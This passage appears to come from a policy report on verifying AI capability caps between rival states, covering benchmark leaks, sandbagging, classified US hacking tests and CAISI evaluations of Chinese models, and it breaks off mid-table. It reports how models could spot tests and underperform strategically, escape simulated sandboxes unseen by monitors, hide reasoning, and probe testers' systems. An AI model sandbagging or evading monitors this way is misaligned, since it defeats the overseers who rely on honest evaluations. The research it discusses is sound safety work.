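Anthropic's later corrections to the model's system card give an idea of the scale. In the single-agent run, an improved detection program flagged three more "unintended solutions", and the score fell from 83.97 to 83.73 per cent. In a run with several agents, it flagged 11. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those 11 problems. The model still solved eight, and the score fell from 86.81 to 86.57 per cent. These changes imply a test of about 1,250 problems, so the 11 cases make up less than 1 per cent of it. The corrections do not distinguish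 cases where the model identified the benchmark from cases where it only came across a published answer.

The effect on the score was tiny, but the incident exposes a weakness in keeping encrypted answers online. Encryption keeps readable answers out of search results and training data, but it offers little protection against a model that can identify the test, find the file and obtain the decryption key, which for a public benchmark must be available to everyone who wants to score it. Blocking known sites helps only with leaks that somebody has already found. The test holder in a treaty should therefore keep the answers on a machine that the model cannot reach, even when the test requires web access.

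### Sandbagging without a leak

*Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control* (2026), by the law firm CMS, reports that UK AISI found models can sometimes sandbag when prompted but had no evidence that they try to do so spontaneously. This is more reassuring for a company testing its own model than for the parties to a treaty, because a state that wants a low score can train its model to underperform.

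Such a state would not need to steal the questions. Suppose a model rates how much each prompt looks like a test, and its ratings for test items and for real requests each follow a bell curve of the same width. With an AUROC of 0.89, the model can then recognise about 54 per cent of test items while mistaking only 5 per cent of real requests for tests. If it fails every item it recognises, its test score drops as far as it would if those items had leaked. A model that can solve 60 per cent of the items would score 0.28 and stay under a cap of 0.40. It would also give a deliberately bad answer to one real request in 20, which the state might well accept.

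Much of what researchers know about sandbagging comes from reading the reasoning that models write out before they answer, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy institute IAPS. That source is becoming less reliable. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that let overseers follow what a model does are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

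The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), gives figures from the report. Without writing down any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving particular content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. In another experiment, UK AISI told models to break out of a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that restricts what a program can do, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 got out without raising an alarm in 45 per cent of the attempts it made, against less than 15 per cent for earlier models. It was a pre-release version without safeguards, and it refused to try in 64 per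 cent of runs. The models were told to do these things, so the results measure what a model could conceal. UK AISI has no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use.

Evaluators have other ways to look for hidden ability, such as the further training that Larsen and colleagues proposed. In December 2025, UK AISI tested ten detection methods in an auditing game. According to Apollo Research (2026), the EU's Code of Practice for developers of general-purpose models requires elicitation methods that minimise the risk of sandbagging, and safety margins to allow for uncertainty. A treaty could also include a margin, but it would have to be large in the example above. To keep true accuracy under 0.40, the parties would have to set the cap on scores at about 0.18, and an honest state whose model scored 0.30 would then be in breach.

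### Why a good result does not settle a model's goals

A model can recognise that it is being tested even if it has never seen the questions. Suppose one model always refuses to help with weapons and another refuses only when it suspects a test. If the second model recognises the test, both will refuse, and the evaluator cannot tell them apart however new the questions are. The second model could behave this way without a hidden plan if it learned in training that good behaviour is rewarded in situations that look like tests.

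Even a model that recognises tests imperfectly could make a test misleading by misbehaving only when it is fairly sure that the situation is real. Under the same assumptions as before, with an AUROC of 0.89, it could misbehave in 28 per cent of real conversations and in only 1 per cent of test items. An evaluator with 100 independent items would then see no misbehaviour about a third of the time. No known model follows such a policy.

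The most promising remedy is to build tests from real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each off after a message from the user and had an unreleased model write the next reply. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations. The models showed signs of suspecting a test about as rarely as in real traffic, and far less often than in traditional tests. The method also correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases where the rate of a type of misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 after release, compared with seven for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. Its worst error for GPT-5.4 was on a fault called calculator hacking, where the team predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the actual rate was 35.2.

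This approach would also make leaks less damaging. Users produce new conversations every day, and a developer that trained its model to behave well on a representative sample of them would mostly be making it behave well in real use. Rival states would have trouble using the approach, though, because the best conversations are on the tested developer's own servers, so the tested side would supply the questions. Williams and colleagues found that public chats still gave informative forecasts, but weaker ones. Ordinary users also rarely ask for things a treaty would forbid, and the team still considers traditional tests crucial for rare dangers. More fundamentally, the Alignment Forum post *The safe to dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* argues that an evaluator can't confirm that a test is realistic enough without data on how the model behaves in deployment, which is what the test was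 supposed to predict.

Access to a model's internals would help with this, up to a point. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple statistical classifier could tell test prompts from real ones using the internal activity of each model studied, whatever its size or design, although at several layers of some models it did worse than chance. An evaluator could set aside results where the model seemed to recognise the test, or suppress that recognition, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5. Anyone can try this with an open-weight model, but with a closed one the evaluator would need the secrets that a rival state guards most closely. The Alignment Forum post points out that these internal measures also need checking against data from deployment.

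Tests of capability are more reliable than tests of intent when a model suspects it is being tested, because a success still proves the skill, provided that the model didn't cheat. Evaluators have to check for cheating. In one UK AISI test of hacking ability, a faulty set-up had made the task impossible, and the model wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into the institute's testing systems, setting off a security alert. Even a success without cheating is of limited use for a treaty cap, because the cap concerns the most a model can do, and a model that recognises the test can hide its full ability.

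## The classified American benchmark of 2026

Epoch AI and the ARC Prize Foundation keep their test questions private but publish what their tests cover and how each model scored. The United States has ordered a test that keeps almost all of this secret. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which requires several agencies to develop a classified benchmark for hacking ability. The National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, has the most authority over it. If a state asked a rival to accept its secret tests, the rival would have to trust a benchmark like this one.

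### Section 3 of the order

Most of the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) deals with protecting computer systems. The test is in Section 3, which gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days, until 1 August, to develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". By the same date, they also had to design a voluntary framework for developers to bring models to the government, including the terms for doing so.

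The order does not further define a covered frontier model. It leaves the "determination" to the NSA director, who consults the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and others. That word could mean setting the threshold or judging a particular model against it, and critics generally assume that the director does both.

Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government up to 30 days of access before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and can help choose those partners. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives critical infrastructure companies as an example of such partners. The 30 days therefore come before the first outside users get the model, possibly well before its public release.

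Under the order, the agencies are to share "such assessments" with developers and researchers "as appropriate". "Such assessments" seems to mean the results, which developers are not guaranteed to receive. The order also does not guarantee anyone access to the questions or the scoring rules.

Section 3 also states that it authorises no mandatory licence or permit for new models. Breaking Defense (2026) quotes Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, who objects that a developer can decline the programme but "can't decline the label". That is true of released models, which the NSA could test as an ordinary customer or, if the weights are public, on its own machines. The agency needs the developer to hand over an unreleased model, so a developer that declines the programme can at least postpone the label.

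### From June to December

The government was reviewing models before the framework existed. Forlini (2026) recounts in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that in June the government effectively took Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market with export controls, then worked with the company on security before the models became available. It also worked closely with OpenAI ahead of the release of GPT-5.6 on 9 July.

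On 3 August a White House official said the framework had been complete by the deadline but declined to describe its contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. Although the benchmark and the threshold were classified, the framework apparently was not. The official said this didn't mean the administration would "broadcast" it to everyone. The next day officials went through it with a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in September that officials did not let anyone scan or photograph the document, so companies were essentially working from memory.

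Public knowledge of the terms comes from people who attended these meetings or heard about them. Axios' *Scoop* (4 August 2026) describes a covered model as one with unpublished weights, state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, with no clear definition of the last two. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment, employees have limited access, and detailed logs record who uses it. Officials from several offices take part. They asked companies for versions as close to release as possible, which makes it harder to submit a cautious version and sell a stronger one. However, the reported terms include no way to check that the released model is the one the government tested.

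Protect Democracy, an American non-profit, asked for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. It wanted the text, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority for the arrangement, as Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) explains. The government soon produced 132 pages of records. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, qualified the headline at once with the words "very partly". In mid-September Protect Democracy narrowed its request to the framework's text, the trusted partners, the legal authority and the terms for joining a related clearinghouse for software flaws. On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director replied that it would release nothing from the 30 records it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds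 All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) goes through the list that came with the letter:

| Withheld records | Pages | Date | Grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July | National security; a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information; privileged advice and deliberation |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security | 7 | 24 May | Privileged advice and deliberation |
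| 28 messages to AI companies about trusted partners | 46 | 25 June to 17 September | National security; the 2015 law; confidential business information |

The messages on this list named partners cleared for early access to a covered model, so officials seem to have been treating at least one model as covered five weeks before the date on the framework. Officials drew the partners from customer lists that the government had received in confidence. The letter also warned that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security", an odd claim about a document that an official had discussed in August as if it were unclassified. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these grounds in the documents it had reviewed by early November.

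The NSA's role appears to be growing. In August its deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not name the companies taking part, according to *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). On 6 December, amid alarm about the security of encryption, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) described an effort by the agency to slow the technology down and likened it to "a secret regulatory regime". If the NSA is making such an effort, the agency that holds the test has its own interest in how fast companies advance, and developers may wonder what else it will do with their results.

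### What secrecy protects

Keeping a test secret makes it harder to train for, and secrecy matters especially for tests of hacking. A realistic hacking test needs software with flaws to find, and a model may have read about public flaws in training. Using flaws known only to the NSA avoids this problem, but each question could then be used to build an attack on anyone who still runs the software. The questions that measure ability best are therefore the most dangerous to publish. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) criticizes the order but grants that classification stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can and can't detect.

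Hiding the threshold also makes it harder for developers to avoid the label by deliberately scoring low. A developer that knows the threshold can train its model to score just below it and keep the rest of its skill. Without that knowledge, it has to guess, and to be safe it must suppress more of an ability that its customers pay for. Some companies may want the label, though. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports fears among smaller developers that customers will prefer "government-approved" models.

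Because the benchmark is classified, an honest developer can't tell in advance whether its model will be covered. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* proposes a compromise modeled on export controls, which use public measures such as processor speed to decide what needs a closer look. Officials would publish a screen based on computing power or capability, update it as models improve and keep the detailed tests classified. This would weaken protection against sandbagging somewhat, but a company could at least find out whether it faced a review.

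Classification does not remove the risk of a leak. The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive model details and threat data in federal systems could attract attackers.

### Criticisms and their remedies

Few critics want the government to publish the questions. Neil Chilson, also of the Abundance Institute, told The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none "to hide how the program works". Londoño (2026) makes the same distinction in *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Londoño argues that outside evaluations are meant to give the public a second opinion on a company's safety claims. If nobody outside knows the criteria, the evaluators or the results, an approval could reflect political favour and a refusal political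 hostility. Londoño would restrict only information that could help an attacker, and would publish the evaluation criteria and the definitions of "covered model" and "state of the art".

That remedy would do little harm to security, since a definition contains no exploits. But outsiders would still be unable to judge whether the test measures what it should. Hickok points out that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress. Fewer public test results may also be available for comparison. The *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office cites reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its findings.

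The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) focuses on the NSA director's power both to set the standard and to decide whether a model meets it, which means no outside expert can catch a mistake. The danger is real, since two in five FrontierMath problems had faults even after expert review. The federation proposes bringing in federally funded research and development centres, non-government bodies that work for agencies under long-term contracts. Its candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and a centre run by MITRE. They have secure buildings and suitable staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision. The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted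 partners.

Such centres could find broken tasks and scoring errors without any questions leaving the classified system, so this proposal is the more useful one for improving the test. The centres would be independent of the companies but much less independent of the government. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would appoint them, and they already work with the agencies, which the federation counts as an advantage. This arrangement might satisfy an American developer, but a foreign government would see one part of the American defence establishment checking another.

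### Analysis: what a rival could learn from a result

At present another state would usually learn nothing, because the American government doesn't announce results. If an American company releases a model without comment, the NSA may have found it to be below the threshold, the NSA may have designated and reviewed it, or the company may have declined to take part. Allies would learn little more. In August, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether any foreign government could become a trusted partner. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed among the unknowns whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with other governments.

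Suppose instead that a treaty capped hacking ability and Washington announced that a model had passed, meaning that it was under the cap. How much this should reassure Beijing depends on how likely Washington would be to announce a pass whatever the test had found. Call that probability q. Suppose also that Beijing starts with even odds that the model is over the cap, and that the test itself gives the wrong answer one time in ten. After the announcement, the probability that the model is over the cap is

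(q + 0.1(1 − q)) / (1 + q).

If Beijing fully trusts the announcement (q = 0), the probability falls from 50 to 10 per cent. If it thinks there is an even chance that the announcement was political (q = 0.5), the probability falls only to about 37 per cent. Improving the NSA's questions would help little if Beijing remained this distrustful, since even a perfect test would lower the probability only to 33 per cent.

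A fail would be more believable under a treaty, because a state gains little by falsely reporting its own breach. The existing label is less believable because it carries no treaty penalty and a government could use it to advertise American strength or to punish a company it disliked. The label also shows only that the model is above some unknown level. If Washington published every label, that level would gradually become less secret, because another state could run its own hacking tests on the released models, rank them and look for where the labels change.

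The framework excludes open-weight models, and Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes a consultant who says it was "never going to be the right tool" for the leading Chinese models. The NSA could still download them and run the classified test. But if the United States found that one had failed, China would not even know what threshold the model was supposed to have crossed.

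### Analysis: what the United States would have to open

The threshold would have to come first, since a state can't promise to stay under a limit it doesn't know. The parties could publish it as a general description of the tasks and a success rate, while keeping the tasks themselves secret. Publishing the threshold would make sandbagging easier again, so the testers would need enough access to look for hidden abilities.

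The other state would also need evidence that the questions are sound and that nobody changed them to suit the result. Before testing begins, the NSA could publish a commitment, a digital fingerprint of the secret test file. Afterwards the other state could pick items at random, read them and confirm that they belong to the file. If 40 of 100 items were faulty, a sample of five would have a 93 per cent chance of including at least one faulty item. If only five items had been rigged, inspectors would have to open 37 to have about a 90 per cent chance of including at least one of them. Every opened item would be useless for later tests, and opening one that relied on an unknown software flaw would reveal that flaw to a rival. The NSA would probably have to write a separate test for the treaty, without its best material.

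Someone outside the American government would then have to watch the test, or at least examine the logs and confirm which model ran. The reported access logs could be a starting point, but only the government and the companies use them now.

Even if all of this were open, the result would apply only to the models that companies choose to submit. The order counts its 30 days back from a planned release to trusted partners, so a company that keeps a powerful model for its own staff never triggers the review. A treaty cap would have to include those models. Section 3 authorises no compulsory licensing, so the United States would probably need a new law before it could promise to test them.

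## American tests of Chinese models and the Chinese response

The NSA keeps its results classified, but since September 2025 CAISI has published the results of its own tests of Chinese models. These tests are the closest existing example of a state testing a rival's AI. No agreement provides for them, and CAISI needed no permission for most of them because the developers had published their models' weights.

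### The first reports

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compares three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. CAISI used 19 benchmarks, some public and others it had built privately with universities and federal agencies. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that CAISI ran the DeepSeek models from local copies of the weights, not through the company's service. The best American model beat V3.1, the strongest of the three DeepSeek models, on almost every benchmark, and solved over 20 per cent more tasks in software engineering and hacking.

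CAISI found that agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely than leading American models to obey malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals, R1-0528 responded to 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, against 8 per cent for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated what CAISI considered inaccurate and misleading narratives of the Chinese Communist Party four times as often as the American models did.

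Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, presented the tests as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said they showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The hijacking results give some support for "dangerous", but the capability results don't, since solving fewer programming tasks doesn't make a model dangerous. The press release would have strengthened any suspicion in Beijing that the Americans had reached their conclusion before running the tests.

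In December 2025 CAISI reported on Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, using the methods of the DeepSeek evaluation. It called Kimi the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in hacking and mathematics. CAISI published the score on every test, so readers can see that this description fits the results badly, because the largest gains were in those two subjects. Kimi scored 50.5 per cent on one hacking test, where V3.1 had scored 36.7, although the two tied on the other. It gained about seven points on each of two mathematics tests, and its 93.1 per cent on one of them was the best result of all seven models, ahead of GPT-5.

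### The secret tests and the eight-month gap

DeepSeek reported that its next major model, V4 Pro, was about level with American models released two months earlier. CAISI (2026) tested it in April and concluded that it was level with GPT-5, which was then about eight months old. Two of the nine benchmarks CAISI ran were held out. One was the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-2, a later version of the grid puzzles, and the other was PortBench, which CAISI built. In PortBench, a model rewrites a command-line program in another programming language, and hidden test cases check whether the new version works.

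Z.ai, a company founded in Beijing, made a similar claim for GLM-5.2 in June, placing its coding ability between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Overall, CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar to an American model released six months earlier, and in hacking to one released four months earlier. Selected scores from the two evaluations, in per cent, are these:

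| Test | Public? | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | Yes | 90 | 91 | 91 | 96 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | Yes | 74 | 75 | 79 | 81 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | Yes | 32 | 39 | 46 | 71 |
| PortBench (programming) | No | 44 | 42 | 60 | 78 |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private (puzzles) | No | 46 | – | 63 | 79 |

The Chinese models nearly keep up on two well-known public tests and fall far behind on both secret ones. Their developers could have caused this by training on the public questions, or at least for them, but that would not explain why V4 Pro trails by about as much on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is also public, as on the secret PortBench. (CAISI estimated the CTF-Archive-Diamond score from part of the test.) Developers may instead practise for the famous tests that customers look up and neglect obscure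 ones, whether secret or not. The scores on GPQA Diamond are also so close to 100 that they leave little room for a gap. To separate these explanations, CAISI would need a secret test built to match a public one, as GSM1k was built to match GSM8K.

PortBench also has a weakness that a Chinese critic could exploit, because it is better hidden from DeepSeek and Z.ai than from their American competitors. CAISI ran the Chinese models on servers it controlled but reached the American ones through cloud services, so the questions left its control only when it tested American models. Nothing suggests that OpenAI or Anthropic used the questions, but if leakage has inflated any scores, they are more likely to be those of American models.

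To turn many scores into one figure, CAISI uses item response theory, a method from school testing that estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question together. A model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

p = σ(θ − δ),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). CAISI then stretches the scale so that 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro received 800 points and GPT-5.5 received 1,260, a difference that multiplies the odds by about 14. GPT-5.5 should therefore solve about 93 per cent of tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

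The formula gives each model a single ability score across all subjects, so the result depends on the mix of tests. In the V4 Pro evaluation, CAISI gave equal weight to five domains, and the only abstract reasoning test it listed was the semi-private ARC-AGI-2. Questions that China cannot read therefore seem to have accounted for a fifth of the overall score, before counting PortBench. The GLM-5.2 evaluation had no abstract reasoning test and added a new hacking benchmark, so its six-month gap is hard to compare with the earlier eight-month gap. CAISI states that it chose the V4 Pro tests in advance and did not select them by their results. Readers could check this if CAISI published a dated commitment before testing.

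### What published weights make possible

For GLM-5.2, CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and installed them on its own cloud servers. Because CAISI sent nothing to Z.ai's service, Z.ai never saw the questions, could not tell when the test was taking place and could not substitute a more cautious version. CAISI could also use PortBench on V4 Pro and again on GLM-5.2 without revealing its questions. Most of the mutual privacy problem disappears in such tests because the model's owner has already published the weights, its main secret.

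The tested side now has to worry that a hostile or careless tester could run its model badly and report a low score. As a precaution, CAISI reproduced Z.ai's own results on two public tests before relying on its set-up. It used the settings Z.ai recommended and, for mathematics, a prompt from Z.ai, because scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without it. It also ran a compressed version of the weights because Z.ai appeared to offer that version to its own users.

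A treaty could copy the first precaution by requiring the tester to match a known public score before running any secret questions. This works when a developer wants its model to score well. Under a cap, the developer might have deliberately used poor settings to get the published score, and matching it would only reproduce those settings. A tester with the weights could look for better settings or train the model further, but CAISI has not gone that far. It left each model's trained-in refusals in place, so even its figures for open-weight models may understate what a determined user could get from them.

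CAISI's comparison of safeguards has a different limitation, because it tested American models with the companies' additional filters switched on and Chinese models from their weights alone, without such filters. The results fairly represent GLM-5.2 for someone who installs it at home, but they may not fairly represent Z.ai's own service. CAISI acknowledges that tests of the Chinese companies' services could produce different results.

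Once the weights are public, many others can test the same model. In August, Z.ai said it would hold back the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, warning that the model was very good at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). CAISI published an assessment of the model's hacking ability on 17 September. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports tests at Anthropic in which simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 could complete 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an openly available model, as AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled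 tests, researchers say* (2026) reports. Japan's AI Safety Institute found GLM-5.3 more than twice as capable as the previous model at writing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

Beijing could discount some of these findings because Anthropic competes with Z.ai and Japan is an American ally. But the findings agree with Z.ai's own warning, and any Chinese institute can download the same file and check them.

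### Closed models and unreleased ones

CAISI has less of an advantage when a model's weights are unavailable. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out between those dates. The two institutes ran only some of their hacking tests because of "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup". They estimated the model's overall hacking ability from a single public benchmark, ExploitBench, whose 41 tasks are based on known flaws in the Chrome browser's software. This estimate has a wider margin of error than those for the other models.

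Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench and never gained full control of a target, while the strongest models did so in about 20 of the 41 tasks. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models, but it completed the attack in one of ten attempts. That one success, which the average does not show, may matter more than the average for a cap on dangerous abilities.

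If a company keeps a model for its own staff, outside testers cannot download it. A state could also let its companies publish the weights of a weakened version and keep the full version private. Publishing weights is voluntary. Chinese companies do it now, when a high score in an American test is good advertising, but their government might tell them to stop if the same score could put China in breach of a treaty.

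### The reported halt in June 2026

Washington can also cut off this evidence. On 10 June 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relayed a newspaper report that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing on the capabilities of leading models. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of the officials who gave the instruction, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. This was about a week after the order that created the classified benchmark. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. In a letter of 30 June, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) asked Cairncross and another White House official to let publication resume.

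CAISI published assessments of Chinese models soon after the reported halt. CAISI (2026) completed its GLM-5.2 assessment on 8 July and released it on 17 July. Reports on Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 followed. These are the only assessments of particular models after the reported halt in NIST's list of the centre's publications. Either somebody lifted the instruction or it never applied to Chinese models. The reports still use American models for comparison, so the halt did not completely hide the American models' scores.

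The United States publishes its findings on Chinese models but classifies its main review of American ones. There is an innocent reason for this, which is that anyone can test published weights, so a report on GLM-5.2 reveals little, whereas a report on an unreleased American model could expose a company's secrets. The practice must still look one-sided from Beijing. Outsiders also cannot tell whether CAISI has tested other Chinese models and withheld the results because the models did well.

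CAISI's official duties add to the difficulty. The centre has been renamed, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists among its tasks assessing "adversary" systems and working to "ensure U.S. dominance of international SI standards", where SI stands for super intelligence. CAISI has nevertheless published several results favourable to Chinese models. V4 Pro was cheaper to use than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, and none of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2. These results are decent evidence that the centre's staff report what they find, but they are unlikely to persuade China to accept it as a judge of treaty compliance.

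### Why each capital distrusts the other's evidence

Dong Ting, who researches international security at Tsinghua University in Beijing, describes mutual distrust in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (2026). Dong writes that Beijing sees an evaluation system based on American companies' closed models as inseparable from those companies' interests, while Washington is little reassured by an open promise of safety that no outsider has verified. Dong's example is Anthropic's Mythos. The standards used to class it as a dangerous frontier system came largely from American institutions, and early access followed geopolitical camps more closely than safety records. Dong accepts that the risks are real but thinks the vocabulary of AI safety has also served to protect American firms and justify export controls.

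Chinese officials have used harsher language about American AI policy as a whole. In September the head of Anthropic, Dario Amodei, called for slowing AI development, holding back China's progress and cooperating with China on safety. In response, the Foreign Ministry warned against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and the state-run *Global Times* called the proposal a "Cold War playbook", as ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reports. These replies concern motives rather than the accuracy of tests, so better measurement alone would not answer them.

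Dong proposes building the means of verification first and letting trust follow, as the superpowers did with nuclear weapons. Third parties would run tests that others can replicate, tamper-evident records would show which model ran, and cryptography would prove facts about a test without revealing the model's weights. Dong concedes that states would still argue about where the test data came from and that models may behave differently when they recognise a test.

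Secret questions make replication hard, though. To repeat PortBench exactly, a Chinese institute would have to read its questions, and CAISI could not safely use them on a Chinese model again.

### Testing in the other direction

A Chinese institute has far fewer options for testing American models. It can download OpenAI's open-weight model, gpt-oss, and test it with secret questions on its own computers, as CAISI did with DeepSeek's models. But the strongest American models are closed, so the institute would have to send its questions to servers its rival controls. Anthropic and OpenAI also restrict access from China, as ABC News notes, and the US government accuses China of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American systems. Thousands of difficult test questions from a Chinese account might look like such an attempt.

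Even a Chinese institute that gained access to the American models would be testing different versions from the ones CAISI tested. For its GLM-5.2 report, CAISI measured the hacking ability of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 without the companies' additional filters, so that refusals would not lower the scores. The public gets those models with the filters on. A Chinese tester might therefore record a refusal where CAISI recorded a working attack, and underestimate the models' hacking ability by an unknown amount.

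Evidence from other countries can fill part of the gap. Dong's example of American systems misbehaving came from Britain's UK AISI, which had reported 19 unauthorised actions by agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models during hacking tests. UK AISI has access that Chinese testers lack. Its findings are also more credible in Beijing when they embarrass an ally's companies, because Britain has no obvious reason to invent them.

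### What a rival could reproduce

A Chinese institute could check CAISI's scores for Chinese models on public tests more easily than CAISI's other findings, because the weights and questions are available and CAISI describes its software, settings and computing budgets in some detail. The institute's scores would not match CAISI's exactly. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 per cent on ExploitBench in CAISI's own report and 24 per cent in the joint report with UK AISI later the same month. A treaty threshold based on this kind of test would need a margin of at least a few points to allow for such differences.

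China could only accept or reject CAISI's scores on PortBench, its private hijacking test and its private sets of dangerous requests. But CAISI has described what a model must do in PortBench, so Chinese engineers could build a test of the same design with other programs and new hidden checks, and run V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 on it. If those models again did much worse than on SWE-bench Verified, CAISI's result would become more credible without either side showing the other its questions.

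CAISI's counts of how often Chinese models repeat Communist Party narratives would remain in dispute even if it published every question. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking's answers matched about 26 per cent of the party's talking points in Chinese and 7 per cent in English. A Chinese institute could probably reproduce these percentages, but it would not accept CAISI's answer key. Joint tests under a treaty would be better without such questions.

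The claim that gets the most attention is that China is a certain number of months behind the United States. It compares a Chinese model's score with an American model's. China can reproduce the Chinese score, but to reproduce the American one it would need the access to closed models that American companies have given CAISI.

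## The joint testing exercises of the AI safety institutes

A state that cannot reproduce its rival's test might accept the result if it took part in the test. So far, only friendly governments have tried joint testing on any scale. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in November 2024. According to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*, about a year later it took its present name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became its coordinator. China does not belong to the network, whose members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

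The network has published three joint exercises. In all three, the institutes mainly wanted to learn how to test the same model and get comparable results, and did not set out to decide whether any model was safe. For *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues looked for a later exercise and had found none by October 2026. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), an account of the network's July meeting in Seoul, covers written guidance and plans for more, but no new exercise.

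| | Pilot, November 2024 | Multilingual exercise, February 2025 | Agent exercise, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
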